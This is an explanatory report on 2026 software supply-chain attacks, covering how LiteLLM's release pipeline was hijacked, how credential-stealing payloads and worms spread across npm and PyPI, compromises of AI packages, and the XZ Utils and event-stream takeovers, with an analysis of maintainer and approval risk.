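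4. **The redirected pipeline.** LiteLLM kept its release machinery in a separate repository. The attacker proposed a change that would make it fetch the package from a malicious repository, but couldn't get the approval needed to merge it. The attacker then used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions and pushed the change through.
5. **The approval.** Normally an authorised engineer starts a release and a special account, tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office, approves it. Earlier that week LiteLLM had relaxed this rule so that it could release more often, and any two engineers could now start and approve a release. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.
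6. **The release.** At about 11:40 UTC on October 21, LiteLLM's pipeline published version 1.107.0 to PyPI and to the registries that host its Docker images, which are ready-to-run copies of the software.

Overwriting the file in May did little good. Anyone could have copied the key while it was public, and GitHub can keep an overwritten version available to people who know its address. Wang's post links to the old file. The key remained valid for another 136 days, until the attacker used it.

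The owner's token was so powerful because it came from GitHub's command-line tool. GitHub issues such a token after the user passes two-factor authentication, so whoever holds the token can skip that step. Wang adds that the holder can also skip the extra login check that GitHub normally requires before an owner makes sensitive changes.

An outside researcher found traces of the third step. *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain* (Zanki, 2026) dates the workflows to the day the attacker got in, 11 days before the malicious release. LiteLLM therefore had 11 days to spot them before the release.

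The company learned of the malicious release shortly before 13:00 UTC, about 80 minutes after publication. PyPI's copy was blocked to new users by 13:23. The Docker images stayed up until 14:20 because LiteLLM had to wake the people who could remove them. Both this attack and the one in March began before 5 a.m. in California, whose time zone LiteLLM uses in its report.

In March, LiteLLM's official Docker image was safe because its build used fixed versions of its dependencies. In October, the official images were malicious, including those under general tags such as `latest` and `main-stable`, which many users download instead of a specific version. Customers who used the company's private enterprise registry were unaffected.

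The cloud security company Wiz estimated that people downloaded the malicious package about 49,000 times (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models stolen Amazon cloud credentials gave access to. Criminals use such credentials to run models at the owner's expense, a practice known as LLMjacking. By October 26, no organisation had publicly confirmed a break-in through the release.

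Wang says that on LiteLLM's other systems, the attacker had also looked mainly for keys to model providers.

### Why the March fixes did not stop the October release

On March 30, LiteLLM announced a new release pipeline called CI/CD v2. Each of its main changes addressed a weakness, and several would have made the March attack much harder, but none could stop an attacker with an owner's access.

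| Change after March | What it protects against | What happened in October |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted Publishing | Theft of a stored PyPI token | The attacker had the approved pipeline publish the release |
| Separate repository for releases | An attacker moving from the code repository to the release credentials | The owner's token worked in both repositories |
| Isolated scans and tests | A hijacked scanner reading release credentials | The attacker added new workflows to steal secrets |
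| Docker release labels that nobody can move | Tampering with an existing release | The attacker published a new release |
| Signed Docker images | Images from outside LiteLLM's pipeline | The pipeline signed the malicious images |

The separate release repository's approval rules worked for a while, blocking the attacker's first attempt and forcing one that was easier to detect. But the rules were settings in LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, so the organisation's owner could turn them off.

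According to the later account of the attack, the release restrictions and the approval rule both depended on the owner's account, and the attacker got the two engineers' tokens by running workflows with the owner's access. One stolen token was therefore enough to get past all of these controls, which makes it hard to accept the statement in LiteLLM's first report that the attacker had to defeat "multiple independent security controls".

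The relaxed approval rule made the attack easier to hide, but it probably didn't decide the outcome. Wang argues that the attacker could have used the owner's token to weaken or remove the stricter rule, and thinks the attacker used separate tokens to avoid leaving conspicuous entries in the logs. This is convincing, but the stricter rule would still have forced the attacker to make another conspicuous change, giving LiteLLM another chance to notice. However, the attacker also switched off the restrictions on the release repository, a very conspicuous change, and the release still went out. An alert about that change, sent to someone available to respond, would have helped more than a second approver.

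A token with fewer permissions would have helped most. LiteLLM could have given the agents their own account, with permission only to propose changes to the repositories they needed. The leaked master key would still have let the attacker into the agent platform, but the token there would not have let them rewrite the release process. Wang acknowledges that the token had no such limits and did not belong to a dedicated account.

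After March, the company hired Veria Labs to audit the gateway and started paying outsiders for reports of flaws. By August it had a new Director of Security, and Dholakia and Jaffer's *August Townhall Updates* reports 79 security fixes that month. Judging by their categories, such as access control and spending limits, most were repairs to the product that customers run. The October attacker, however, came in through one of LiteLLM's internal tools.

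LiteLLM was also adopting AI agents quickly. On the day the master key leaked, it published a blog post titled *How we built a background agent to cover 30% of our backlog*. An agent that writes code needs a way to submit it, and giving it a senior employee's token is the quickest way to get it running. That token then sits on a server that the release team may not consider part of the release process.

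### What LiteLLM has changed since October

LiteLLM's first response was to lock its public registries, remove everyone from its GitHub organisation except one account it trusted, and begin revoking every token for every internal system and supplier. Revoking every token addressed the mistake from May, when staff had worked from a list of exposed keys and missed one. This approach is more disruptive, but it doesn't depend on anyone remembering where each key is.

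On October 30, in *What we are changing after October 21*, LiteLLM accepted that its work after March had not prevented the second attack. By then it had replaced the key it used to sign Docker images. Since November 15, starting with a development version of 1.111.0, it has signed releases without a stored key, so there is no longer a permanent signing key to steal. An attacker who hijacks the pipeline could still sign a malicious release.

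On November 2, LiteLLM also announced a new release schedule and a trial of a long-term support version, which receives fixes for longer so that users don't have to keep upgrading. LiteLLM had relaxed its approval rule in October to speed up releases, so a less hurried schedule removes one reason to relax it again. Users who stay on a supported older version also have less reason to install a new release on the day it appears.

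Two other projects deal with accidental flaws in LiteLLM's code. One is a private registry, available since November 12, through which LiteLLM shares fixes for the most severe flaws before making them public. The company worries that attackers can use AI agents to work out from a public fix how to exploit the flaw before users have upgraded. Trail of Bits, in partnership with OpenAI, also finished a review in November that will lead to several weeks of security fixes. Both projects should make LiteLLM gateways harder to break into, but neither would have stopped the March or October releases, in which attackers added malicious code after LiteLLM's developers had written theirs.

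## What the malicious code does and how it spreads

Downloading a compromised release does no harm until something runs its payload, the malicious code it carries. Depending on how the attacker built the release, the payload runs when someone installs the package, when a program imports it, or whenever Python starts.

### When the payload runs

The axios releases ran their payload through an npm installation script. In October 2026, attackers also used an installation script in version 0.5.144 of the package from Tensorlake, an AI infrastructure company (Daws, 2026, *ChainDrop supply chain attack injects credential-stealing worm into Tensorlake SDK*). The payload ran during installation, before anyone had used the package, so deleting the package even a minute later was too late.

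Most Python packages come as wheels, ready-built files that pip only has to unpack. Averlon's *GHSA-wx9m-wx4f-4cmg*, a copy of Mistral's advisory on GitHub, explains that installing a wheel runs none of the package's code. If a package comes as source code instead, pip runs its build instructions, where an attacker could hide a payload.

Attackers on PyPI often use code that runs on import, when a program loads the package. The malicious `mistralai` 2.4.6 worked this way, and only on Linux. A developer who installed it but never imported it was safe. But it's hard to be sure it was never imported, because a test or another package may import it without the developer noticing.

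According to the security company HiddenLayer, the payload in LiteLLM 1.82.7 ran only when a program loaded the code for LiteLLM's gateway, so programs that used LiteLLM only as a library may never have triggered it. The startup file in version 1.82.8 ran the payload whenever Python started, even if no program imported LiteLLM. HiddenLayer counts 102,293 downloads of 1.82.8 and 16,846 of 1.82.7, so 1.82.8 made up about 86% of the total. PyPI wrote that the malware ran on install. That is nearly right for 1.82.8, since Python often starts again within seconds of an install, but it doesn't fit HiddenLayer's description of 1.82.7.

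A startup payload runs even if the installed package is never used, because any Python script in the same environment will start it. pip is itself a Python program, so even uninstalling the package will usually run the payload once more. *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers used the same method in that version, released in October. They used it again in November in `agent-framework`, Microsoft's package for building AI agents.

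### Why uninstalling may leave the malware behind

Uninstalling a package removes the files that came with it, but not programs that the payload has since put elsewhere. The March LiteLLM payload set up a background service that kept checking a server for another program to run. CanisterWorm, malware that spread through npm the same month, also installed a service, and Aikido found that Linux would restart the service automatically if it stopped. On Windows, the payload in the `telnyx` package copied a program into the startup folder so that it would run at the next login.

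Some later malware can also use AI coding agents to stay on a machine, according to Datadog Security Labs.

A build can also reinstall a malicious release weeks after PyPI deleted it, if the build uses a lock file, cache, container image or private copy of the registry that still includes that version. Mistral AI's *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026) tells users to check all four for it.

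### What it takes and how the data leaves

Read (2026), in *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised*, gives a detailed account of one theft. The first malicious version of `agent-framework` did the following:

1. It copied environment variables if their names contained terms such as TOKEN, SECRET, AWS, GITHUB or OPENAI.
2. It searched the environment variables of up to 300 other running processes for values that looked like secrets.
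3. It copied up to 60 files, including saved logins for Azure (Microsoft's cloud), for package registries and for Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing AI models.
4. On an Azure machine, it requested temporary access tokens for 12 kinds of service, including storage and AI.

A second version followed 33 minutes later and could also request identity tokens inside a GitHub workflow. If a company's Azure account trusts that workflow, the attacker can exchange such a token for access to the account, even if the company has no stored password to steal. Unit 42 describes a worm that also collects short-lived identity tokens from automated workflows. Short expiry times limit what a thief can do later, but offer little protection while the payload runs on a machine that can request new tokens.

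Payloads differ in what else they look for. The March LiteLLM payload stole cryptocurrency wallets and the history of typed commands. Aikido reports that in April 2026, a compromised release of the command-line tool for Bitwarden, a password manager, stole credentials for AI coding tools.

The March LiteLLM payload encrypted the data with a random key before sending it, then encrypted that key with a second one so that only the attackers could recover it. It sent the result to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own and had been registered the day before. Even a company that had recorded all its network traffic could see only that data had left, not which passwords were in it, so it had to assume that the attackers had every credential on the machine.

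The `agent-framework` payload sent everything in one request to webhook.site, a free public service for inspecting web requests, and didn't try again if that failed. The service's free tier accepts only 100 requests per address, much like the one the Ultralytics attacker used in 2024. Read and his colleagues at Wiz confirmed that it had captured at most 50.

### What else payloads do

Mining cryptocurrency, as the Ultralytics releases did, is a fairly mild outcome, and people tend to notice it because it slows the machine down.

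The March LiteLLM payload also tried to spread inside companies. Many organisations run their software on Kubernetes, which distributes programs across a group of machines called a cluster. If the payload was running in a cluster, it tried to list all the machines and start a program with high privileges on each one to install the same background service. A single infected program with enough permissions could therefore compromise the whole cluster.

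On Windows, the Telnyx payload was a remote access tool. Akamai's *The Telnyx SDK on PyPI Compromise* (2026) lists its commands for reading files, starting and stopping programs, and opening an interactive command line. Aikido describes a campaign on npm and PyPI that turned servers into hidden relays for language-model traffic.

Some malware can destroy data. OX Security reports that the version that spread in May 2026 monitored the tokens it had stolen and included code to wipe the machine. In the August wave, Phoenix Security found a watcher that activated when someone revoked a stolen GitHub token. Victims normally revoke stolen tokens first, so a quick response would trigger the watcher.

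### How one compromised package leads to the next

A worm is malware that spreads by itself. On a package registry, it does so by stealing the right to publish:

1. A developer or a release pipeline installs a compromised release, and the payload runs.
2. The payload finds a publishing token for npm or PyPI.
3. It lists the packages that the token can publish.
4. It adds itself to those packages, raises their version numbers and publishes them.
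5. Other developers install the new versions, and some of them have publishing tokens too.

Spreading through stolen publishing tokens works best against people who write packages, since most other victims have no such token. The malicious code can also cross easily from one programming language to another. A developer who maintains both a JavaScript and a Python package may keep both tokens on one laptop, so a malicious npm package can lead to a compromised release on PyPI.

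The Shai-Hulud worm spread through npm this way in September 2025, and a second wave followed that November. Its successors in 2026 appeared at much shorter intervals.

CanisterWorm appeared in March, after the attack on the Trivy scanner. It fetched each package's original description before publishing a malicious version, so the package's page still looked normal. The Bitwarden release in April contained a worm labelled "Shai-Hulud: The Third Coming". Expel's *More supply chain compromises* describes another CanisterWorm campaign that month, which tried to infect its victims' packages on both npm and PyPI.

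The wave of May 11 was far larger. SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* (2026) counts 404 malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages, `mistralai` and one from Guardrails AI. SafeDep calls this the first campaign to span both registries, though the April malware had already been built to do so.

Someone using the name TeamPCP released the worm's source code, with a false date of January 1, 2099. Datadog matched the code to files from earlier attacks. Anyone can now adapt it, so finding it in a new attack is weak evidence of who was responsible.

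On August 4, attackers compromised `keyv`, `flat-cache` and `file-entry-cache`, three JavaScript packages with more than 500 million combined weekly downloads. Raj (2026) reports in *NPM Malware Compromises keyv and cacheable with 500M+ Weekly Downloads* that the same payload then appeared in hundreds of other packages under several maintainers' accounts. According to OSV's *MAL-2026-11658* (2026), the worm later found a token belonging to a maintainer at a different publisher, OneReach, and republished packages there. In October, the Tensorlake release carried malware that Socket's *TensorLake npm SDK Compromised in ChainDrop Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Attack* (2026) links to the same family.

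### AI packages and Telnyx in 2026

Between April and November 2026, attackers compromised packages from at least seven AI projects other than LiteLLM. The table also includes Telnyx, whose package was compromised in the same campaign as LiteLLM's.

| Reported | Package | Malicious versions | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 27 | `telnyx` | 4.87.1, 4.87.2 | 3 h 42 min or 6 h 22 min |
| April 22 | `xinference` | 2.6.0, 2.6.1, 2.6.2 | no figure |
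| April 30 | `pytorch-lightning` | 2.6.2, 2.6.3 | no figure |
| May 12 | `mistralai` (PyPI) | 2.4.6 | about 3 hours |
| June 8 | `ensmallen` | 0.8.101 | no figure |
| September 23 | `MemoryOS` (PyPI) | 2.0.34 | no figure |
| September 23 | MemTensor's OpenClaw plugin (npm) | 0.1.21, 0.1.23, 0.1.25 | no figure |
| October 8 | Tensorlake (npm) | 0.5.144 | no figure |
| November 17 | `agent-framework` | 1.26.1, 1.26.2 | about 55 minutes |

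**Telnyx.** PyPI puts the exposure window at 3 hours 42 minutes, from upload to quarantine, but Telnyx (2026) puts it at 6 hours 22 minutes, from 03:51 to 10:13 UTC. The longer window is safer for checking old install logs. The first malicious version was broken. The attackers published a working one 16 minutes later, according to Averlon's *GHSA-955r-262c-33jc*, a copy of the company's GitHub advisory. The package downloaded the rest of its malware hidden inside sound files. Telnyx said the attack had not affected its own platform or exposed customer data, and it has since moved to Trusted Publishing.

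**Xinference** runs AI models on a company's own servers. OSV's *MAL-2026-3000* (2026) traces the attack to a malicious pull request that took secrets from the project's build machine. Three malicious releases followed. Gurucul's *Xinference PyPI Supply Chain Attack* recounts that a user noticed and reported unusual activity on a server while installing version 2.6.2, and that the co-founder of the company behind Xinference confirmed the project was "under attack". The maintainers then yanked all three versions. pip still installs a yanked version if someone requests that exact version number, so yanking did not help anyone who had already pinned a malicious version in a dependency file.

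The payload looked like TeamPCP's work, but the group denied responsibility and blamed a copycat. *TeamPCP strikes again* (Satou, 2026) attributes the attack to TeamPCP, with the denial noted in an update above the report. A criminal group's denial is weak evidence, but so is the resemblance, since anyone who had downloaded an earlier malicious release could copy its code.

**PyTorch Lightning.** Researchers use this library to organise the code that trains a model. Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* (2026) says that attackers took over the publisher's account, and that the payload stole credentials and published infected packages. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026) reproduces an advisory from Lightning AI, the company behind the library. When last updated on May 12, however, the advisory still described the root cause as under investigation.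 The company had replaced all the credentials used in its release process, and it told users of either malicious version to replace theirs, rebuild their systems and go back to version 2.6.1.

The May worm infected Mistral through TanStack, a collection of JavaScript packages for building websites. Mistral's investigation found that a developer's device was involved. As a result, malicious versions of Mistral's packages appeared on both registries. The nine npm versions did nothing because their installation script pointed to a file that didn't exist.

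The PyPI version worked, but it contained only a small program that downloaded the real payload from the attackers' server. JFrog found that the server at first sent only a text crediting TeamPCP, and later sent a program that stole credentials. Some people who imported `mistralai` early may therefore have lost nothing, but they would have had trouble proving it, and examining the package alone would not have shown whether they had.

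StepSecurity (2026) found the same payload in Ensmallen, a package for machine learning on graphs, and in a group of bioinformatics packages. In all of them, the payload ran when the package was imported.

MemTensor makes MemOS, software that gives AI agents a long-term memory. In *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack*, Zanki (2026) reported malicious versions of MemTensor's PyPI package and of its npm plugin for OpenClaw, an AI assistant that runs on the user's own computer. In *首波AI代理記憶體供應鏈攻擊現蹤 npm與PyPI平台遭蠕蟲入侵*, 林 (2026) reported that these versions had appeared between 02:23 and 05:55 UTC that morning.

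npm has an option that blocks installation scripts, but it was no use here. The plugin's payload started when OpenClaw started, and again each time the assistant looked something up in its memory. With every lookup, the plugin also passed the user's current prompt to the malware. People tell their assistants about contracts, health problems and unreleased code, and a company can't replace those the way it replaces a password.

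The attackers had changed MemTensor's GitHub workflows to capture its publishing tokens just before a release. Antipov (2026) reports in *Один червь одновременно захватил npm и PyPI* that nobody had confirmed how they got permission to make those changes. The malware could publish itself to both npm and PyPI, but researchers at Aikido found no sign that it had spread beyond MemTensor. By September 28 the registries no longer offered the malicious versions.

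### Confirmed harm to organisations

Mercor, which supplies AI companies with training data, is the best-known victim of the March LiteLLM compromise. Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, reports that Mercor lost Meta as a customer because of the breach. The loss was serious, but it had not put investors off, and by July Mercor was in talks that would double its valuation to $20 billion.

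Mistral and LiteLLM are also confirmed cases; LiteLLM lost its publishing token through Trivy. Companies that publish packages are probably over-represented among the known victims because a malicious release makes the theft public. A company whose cloud keys were copied may never find out, or may decide not to tell anyone. Criminals may also use stolen credentials months later. Akamai reports that the ransomware group Vect announced a partnership with TeamPCP after the March attacks, which would give Vect a way into companies that had not replaced their keys.

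Download counts can't fill this gap. The `agent-framework` attack is a rare case in which there is something better to compare them with:

- The package normally has about 41,000 downloads a week, a number that appeared in Wiz's report on the day of the attack.
- That is about four a minute, so at the usual rate people would have downloaded the package roughly 220 times in the 55 minutes that a malicious version was available. Some of those downloads would have been of older, clean versions.
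- The attackers' collection address captured at most 50 requests. One machine could have sent several, because the payload ran whenever Python started.

The malicious code therefore stole data from at most 50 machines, or about 0.1% of the weekly download figure. Even so, a single request could contain working keys to a company's cloud account, code and package registry.

No such limit is known for the March LiteLLM releases, whose attackers ran their own collection server. The download count for those releases probably includes some copies of version 1.82.7 whose payload never ran. The estimate of 2,500 affected organisations covers those whose credentials the attackers may have obtained, whether or not they used them.

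## Why dependence on one unsupported maintainer is a risk

Most of the AI packages that attackers compromised in 2026 came from companies. But those packages depend on many smaller ones, and a lot of the smaller ones have a single volunteer who reviews every change and publishes every release. This arrangement creates five separate problems:

1. An attacker who steals one person's login or token controls the package.
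2. Nobody else reads the maintainer's changes, so a mistake or a malicious change goes straight to users.
3. A tired maintainer may hand the project to a stranger who offers to help.
4. When the maintainer is asleep, ill or on holiday, nobody can publish a fix.
5. If the maintainer leaves for good, known flaws stay in the package, and someone else may get hold of the unused account.

These problems need different remedies. A passkey makes a login hard to steal, for example, but it doesn't help a maintainer who is worn out and about to give the project away.

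### How a patient newcomer took over XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a set of file-compression tools that many Linux systems include. Lasse Collin designed its file format between 2005 and 2008 with help from others, and in 2021 he was still maintaining the project, unpaid. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs what happened next from the project's emails and code history.

In October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a small, harmless patch, and more followed. Collin had merged four of them by April 22, 2022, when a "Jigar Kumar" began complaining that patches took too long. In May, a "Dennis Ens" asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version. Collin apologised for being slow. He said Tan had been helping him and might get a bigger role because his own resources were too limited.

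On June 7, Kumar wrote that nothing would progress until the project had a new maintainer. Collin replied that he hadn't lost interest but that his ability to care had been limited, mostly by long-term mental health problems. He added that XZ was "an unpaid hobby project". Ens said he was sorry to hear it and suggested that Collin pass on part of the work. By June 29, Collin was calling Tan "practically a co-maintainer already".

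Kumar and Ens told Collin he was letting his users down, while Tan offered to help. Kumar and Ens were probably fake identities. Brian Krebs, a security journalist, observed that many of the email addresses involved had never appeared elsewhere online, even in leaked data.

By the end of 2022 Tan could merge changes directly, and in March 2023 Tan published a release for the first time. Two days later, Tan changed a setting so that Google's automated bug-finding service would send its reports on XZ to Tan. The attack itself came in early 2024:

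1. On February 23, Tan added a backdoor, hidden inside files that looked like test data. A compression tool needs strange and broken files for its tests, so nobody expected to be able to read them.
2. The next day, Tan published version 5.6.0. The archive that people downloaded contained an altered build script that was missing from the public source code. When a Linux distribution built its own package from the archive, the script added the backdoor.
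3. On Debian, Fedora and some other systems, the SSH server, which administrators use to log in remotely, loads XZ's library through another component. The backdoor let the attacker run any command on such a server without logging in.
4. Version 5.6.0 caused crashes and error reports on some systems. Tan published 5.6.1 on March 9 to stop them, with a false explanation of the cause.
5. Tan and a "Hans Jansen", who had contributed some of the groundwork in 2023, pressed Linux distributions to adopt the new versions.

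Andres Freund, a software developer, found the backdoor by accident. He noticed that SSH logins on his Debian test systems used a lot of processor time and that a memory-checking tool reported errors. A failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He first suspected Debian's copy of the package, then traced the problem to XZ itself. He warned the public on March 29 in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), five weeks after the release of XZ 5.6.0. By then the backdoor had mostly reached pre-release versions of Linux distributions, so few production servers had it.

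XZ had two maintainers, but this gave users little protection because one of them, Tan, was the attacker. A second person reading every change on GitHub would have seen the test files but not the altered build script, which was only in the release archive. Comparing the archive with the source code might not have exposed the script either, because release archives normally include some build files that aren't in the source code. The best check would have been for Collin, the other maintainer, to build the release himself and compare the result with Tan's.

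In *XZ backdoor*, Collin, writing as Larhzu (2024), says that Tan created and signed both malicious archives but had access only to what the project kept on GitHub. Only Collin had access to the main website and his own code server, which made the project easier to recover. GitHub suspended both men's accounts and restored Collin's on April 2. He published clean releases on May 29, two months after Freund's warning.

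### event-stream and ctx

Whoever attacked `event-stream`, a JavaScript package for handling streams of data, did not need a pressure campaign because its creator, Dominic Tarr, had lost interest in it. According to Wayne's *STAMPing on event-stream*, Tarr made his last significant contribution in 2014 and after that only merged other people's changes. Almost 4,000 packages still used `event-stream`, directly or through another package.

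In 2018, a user called right9ctrl made several useful contributions to `event-stream` and offered to take it over, and Tarr transferred the package. According to CNCF's *The event-stream vulnerability*, right9ctrl released a version on September 4 with a new dependency, `flatmap-stream`, created for the attack. Its code was meant to steal bitcoin. According to npm's *Details about the event-stream incident*, the registry's security team heard about the attack on November 26, nearly 12 weeks later. The team removed `flatmap-stream` and the affected version of `event-stream`, and took ownership of `event-stream`.

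Tarr was following the custom of the time when he gave right9ctrl publishing rights. In Increment's *The rise of few-maintainer projects*, he explains that npm developers had commonly shared these rights since the early days, and that right9ctrl had looked like "someone who was actually trying to help me". He mentions a popular 2013 blog post that advised maintainers to give commit access to anyone who sent them a change. The advice was meant to relieve people maintaining projects alone. Up to three of the compromises in Valsorda's survey, including XZ Utils, also began with a handover.

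The `ctx` package on PyPI shows what can happen when an owner neglects an account instead of giving it away. In May 2022 an attacker took it over through an expired domain. This kind of attack works as follows:

1. A maintainer registers with PyPI using an email address at a personal domain.
2. The maintainer stops paying for the domain, and it expires.
3. The attacker buys the domain and sets up the same email address.
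4. The attacker asks PyPI to reset the password, and the reset link arrives in the attacker's inbox.

PyPI now looks up the status of any email domain that it hasn't checked in the past 30 days. If the domain is expiring, PyPI stops treating the address as verified. Willison reports that PyPI did this to more than 1,800 addresses between early June and mid-August 2025. Most of these addresses, all on lapsed domains, were probably never targeted, but a stranger could have used any of them to get into a PyPI account. A domain usually has a grace period of several weeks before anyone else can register it, so a monthly check should normally catch the expiry in time.

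PyPI has also required two-factor authentication for publishing since the start of 2024, so an attacker with only the maintainer's email should no longer be able to publish. Neither measure would have helped with XZ Utils or `event-stream`, because the owners of both projects gave the attackers access voluntarily.

### How many packages have one maintainer

About half of the roughly 13,000 npm packages with more than a million downloads in the month studied had one maintainer, according to Open Source Security (2025), a blog that used data from ecosyste.ms, a public catalogue of open-source projects. Of the 11.8 million projects in the whole catalogue, about 7 million had one maintainer, and for another 4 million the number was unknown. On npm, about 900,000 people maintained more than 4 million single-maintainer projects, an average of over four each, so one stolen login can often compromise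 several packages.

In *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities*, Tsakpinis, Schwenger and Pretschner (2026) mapped the dependencies between 718,750 Python packages on PyPI and identified the 730 whose upkeep matters most to the rest. Of these, 311 (42.6%) had one maintainer.

The 42.6% is only a rough guide to how many people can publish each package, because the count depends on who owns the code on GitHub. If a package's repository belonged to a personal account, Tsakpinis and colleagues counted one maintainer, even if the owner had given other people full access. If it belonged to an organisation, they counted the members, including people who may never have touched the package. PyCoders, a Python newsletter, also points out that registry data leaves out many of the people who review changes, answer bug reports or raise money.

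*What are Weak Links in the npm Supply Chain?* (2021) found an average of 1.7 maintainers per package across 1.5 million npm packages. *Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019) found an average of 1.35 across npm, and 2.83 among the 5,000 most popular packages.

Zimmermann and colleagues also measured how far one person's influence extends. They collected the dependencies of 676,539 npm packages as of April 2018, along with the 199,327 accounts that could publish them. For each account, they counted every package that depended, directly or indirectly, on something the account could publish:

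- The average package relied on about 80 others, and on about 40 people who could publish them.
- 391 accounts could each affect more than 10,000 packages.
- 20 accounts could together reach more than half of npm.
- 1,165 packages reached at least as many others as `event-stream` did, so the attacker had plenty of equally good targets.

These numbers are upper limits on what an attacker could reach. The study counted a dependency even if its version rule would have blocked a new malicious release, and npm has changed a lot since 2018. But the number of people an average package relied on had almost doubled in the three years before that.

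There is little evidence about AI packages specifically. PulseAugur's *AI developer supply chain vulnerable* relays a social media post about 973 npm packages for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI models to tools and data. According to the post, 71% had one maintainer. The figure is second-hand, and it doesn't show that AI packages are unusual, since many MCP packages are new and small, and such packages usually start with one person.

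Maintainer counts also don't show who is paid. Only 245 of the 730 important Python packages (33.6%) linked to a donation page. A package without a link may depend on an unpaid volunteer or on a salaried team that doesn't need donations.

### The bus factor and project-health scores

The bus factor, or truck factor, is the smallest number of people whose departure would stall a project. A common way to estimate it is to count the changes each person has made to the code and find the smallest group responsible for more than half of them.

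Suppose a project has 1,000 changes, of which Ana made 450, Ben 200, Chloe 150 and others the rest. Ana's 45% is below the threshold, but she and Ben together made 65%, so the bus factor is two. If only Ana can publish releases, however, the project can't release anything without her, and the bus factor doesn't reflect this. It may also count someone who wrote most of the code years ago and has since left.

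The number of people who can publish a package is an imperfect measure of its safety. When Tan, who later put a backdoor in XZ Utils, gained publishing rights, the number of people who could release the software rose from one to two, which made the project look safer by that measure.

Project-health scores are meant to show whether someone is still looking after a package. One widely used example is Scorecard, from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). Its "Maintained" check gives a project 0 to 10 points based on changes and replies to issues in the past 90 days.

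This check gives zero to packages that are finished. Nesbitt (2026) points out in *Showing our work* that six Python packages, including `six`, `idna` and PyYAML, had a Maintained score of zero in Tsakpinis and colleagues' data. Their code works and rarely needs to change, and between 90,000 and 200,000 packages depend on each of them.

Missing data can also produce a bad score. In *The mismeasure of open source* (2026), Nesbitt explains that a project with no issues on GitHub may have no users, or may track its bugs somewhere else. A project without a funding file may have no money, or may have three full-time maintainers paid by a large company. Most scoring systems he has seen record a zero in such cases or drop the project, when they should record "unknown".

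### Whether anyone answers

A more useful test is whether a maintainer would respond to a report. In *Weekend at Bernie's*, Nesbitt (2026) tried to measure this for 8,606 of the most heavily used packages on 16 package managers. He examined a year of activity in their 5,874 code repositories and sorted them into four groups.

| State | Evidence from the past year | All repositories | PyPI only (458) |
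|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Regular changes by people, or a release | 48.8% | 73.1% |
| Dormant | Little development, but someone with access responded or made a change | 20.2% | 15.9% |
| Dead | Archived, or nobody with access responded to reports and proposals | 12.1% | 8.1% |
| Unknown | No activity and no reports to respond to | 18.9% | 2.8% |

Nearly three-quarters of Python repositories are active, which is better than average. The method is fairly cautious, because a quiet project counts as dead only if its owner has archived it or ignored people who got in touch.

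Nesbitt later described the dormant 20% as "one tired person away" from being dead, but his data support this for only part of the group. In 156 of the roughly 1,190 dormant repositories, exactly one person with access had done anything that year.

Slow responses and abandonment do more damage when a package has an accidental flaw than when it has a malicious release. A registry can quarantine a malicious release without the maintainer's help, as PyPI did with LiteLLM in March, but to repair a flaw, someone has to write a fix and publish it under the package's name. Even quarantine depends on very few people, as the title of Hopper (2026) indicates: *PyPI Moved 1.92 Exabytes Last Year. Its Safety Team Is One Person*.

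Volunteers often write fixes for unmaintained packages. In 243 of the dead repositories, someone had proposed at least one change in the past year, and nobody had merged any. Some of these changes were repairs. Across the dead and dormant groups, 1,414 packages each had only one account that could publish them. If that account's owner has gone, a finished repair can't reach users through the registry. Nesbitt found 110 published security warnings that listed no repaired version.

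An abandoned package can also stop users from installing a fix for another package. If the abandoned package's version rules exclude the fixed release, no maintainer is left to change them.

Until recently, few people searched small, old packages for flaws. Nesbitt argues that AI has made searching so easy that projects where nobody reads reports will now receive far more of them.

### Whether more maintainers make a package safer

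Attackers compromised LiteLLM and Ultralytics even though each had a company behind it. Axios had more than one contributor, but the attackers needed only Jason Saayman's login. A bigger team can even increase the risk, because each additional person who can publish has credentials that attackers could steal.

The rules for publishing matter more than the number of people, as a simple calculation shows. It assumes that each person independently has a 2% chance of being compromised in a given year.

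- **One publisher.** The chance of a malicious release is 2%.
- **Five publishers, each able to publish alone.** The attacker needs any one of them. The chance that all five stay safe is 0.98⁵, or 90.4%, so the risk is 9.6%.
- **Five publishers, two of whom must approve.** The attacker needs at least two. The chance that exactly one is compromised is 5 × 0.02 × 0.98⁴, or 9.2%. Subtracting this from 9.6% leaves about 0.4%.

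Adding four colleagues therefore makes the risk almost five times as high if each can publish alone, but cuts it to about a fifth if two must approve. The 2% annual takeover risk per account is only for comparison. If it applied to npm's 199,327 publishers in 2018, attackers would have taken over about 4,000 accounts a year, far more than the known attacks suggest.

The 0.4% is too low because compromises are not independent. Colleagues receive the same phishing emails. Hopper reports that four PyPI maintainers entered their details on the same fake login page in July 2025, in the campaign that led to the malicious `num2words` releases. The video-call attackers targeted many Rust developers at once. Colleagues also install the same packages, so one compromised dependency can steal credentials from the whole team.

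A project's maintainers may share systems. In Wang's account of the October attack on LiteLLM, a token stolen from one owner gave the attacker access to two engineers' tokens. Those two tokens were enough to start and approve the release because LiteLLM had relaxed its approval rule that week.

Suppose there is also a 1% yearly chance of a single event that exposes at least two of the five people. The risk with two approvers then rises from 0.4% to 1.4%, which is not much better than the risk with one careful person working alone. A second approver helps most when the two approvers use separate devices and accounts, and no administrator can switch the rule off unnoticed.

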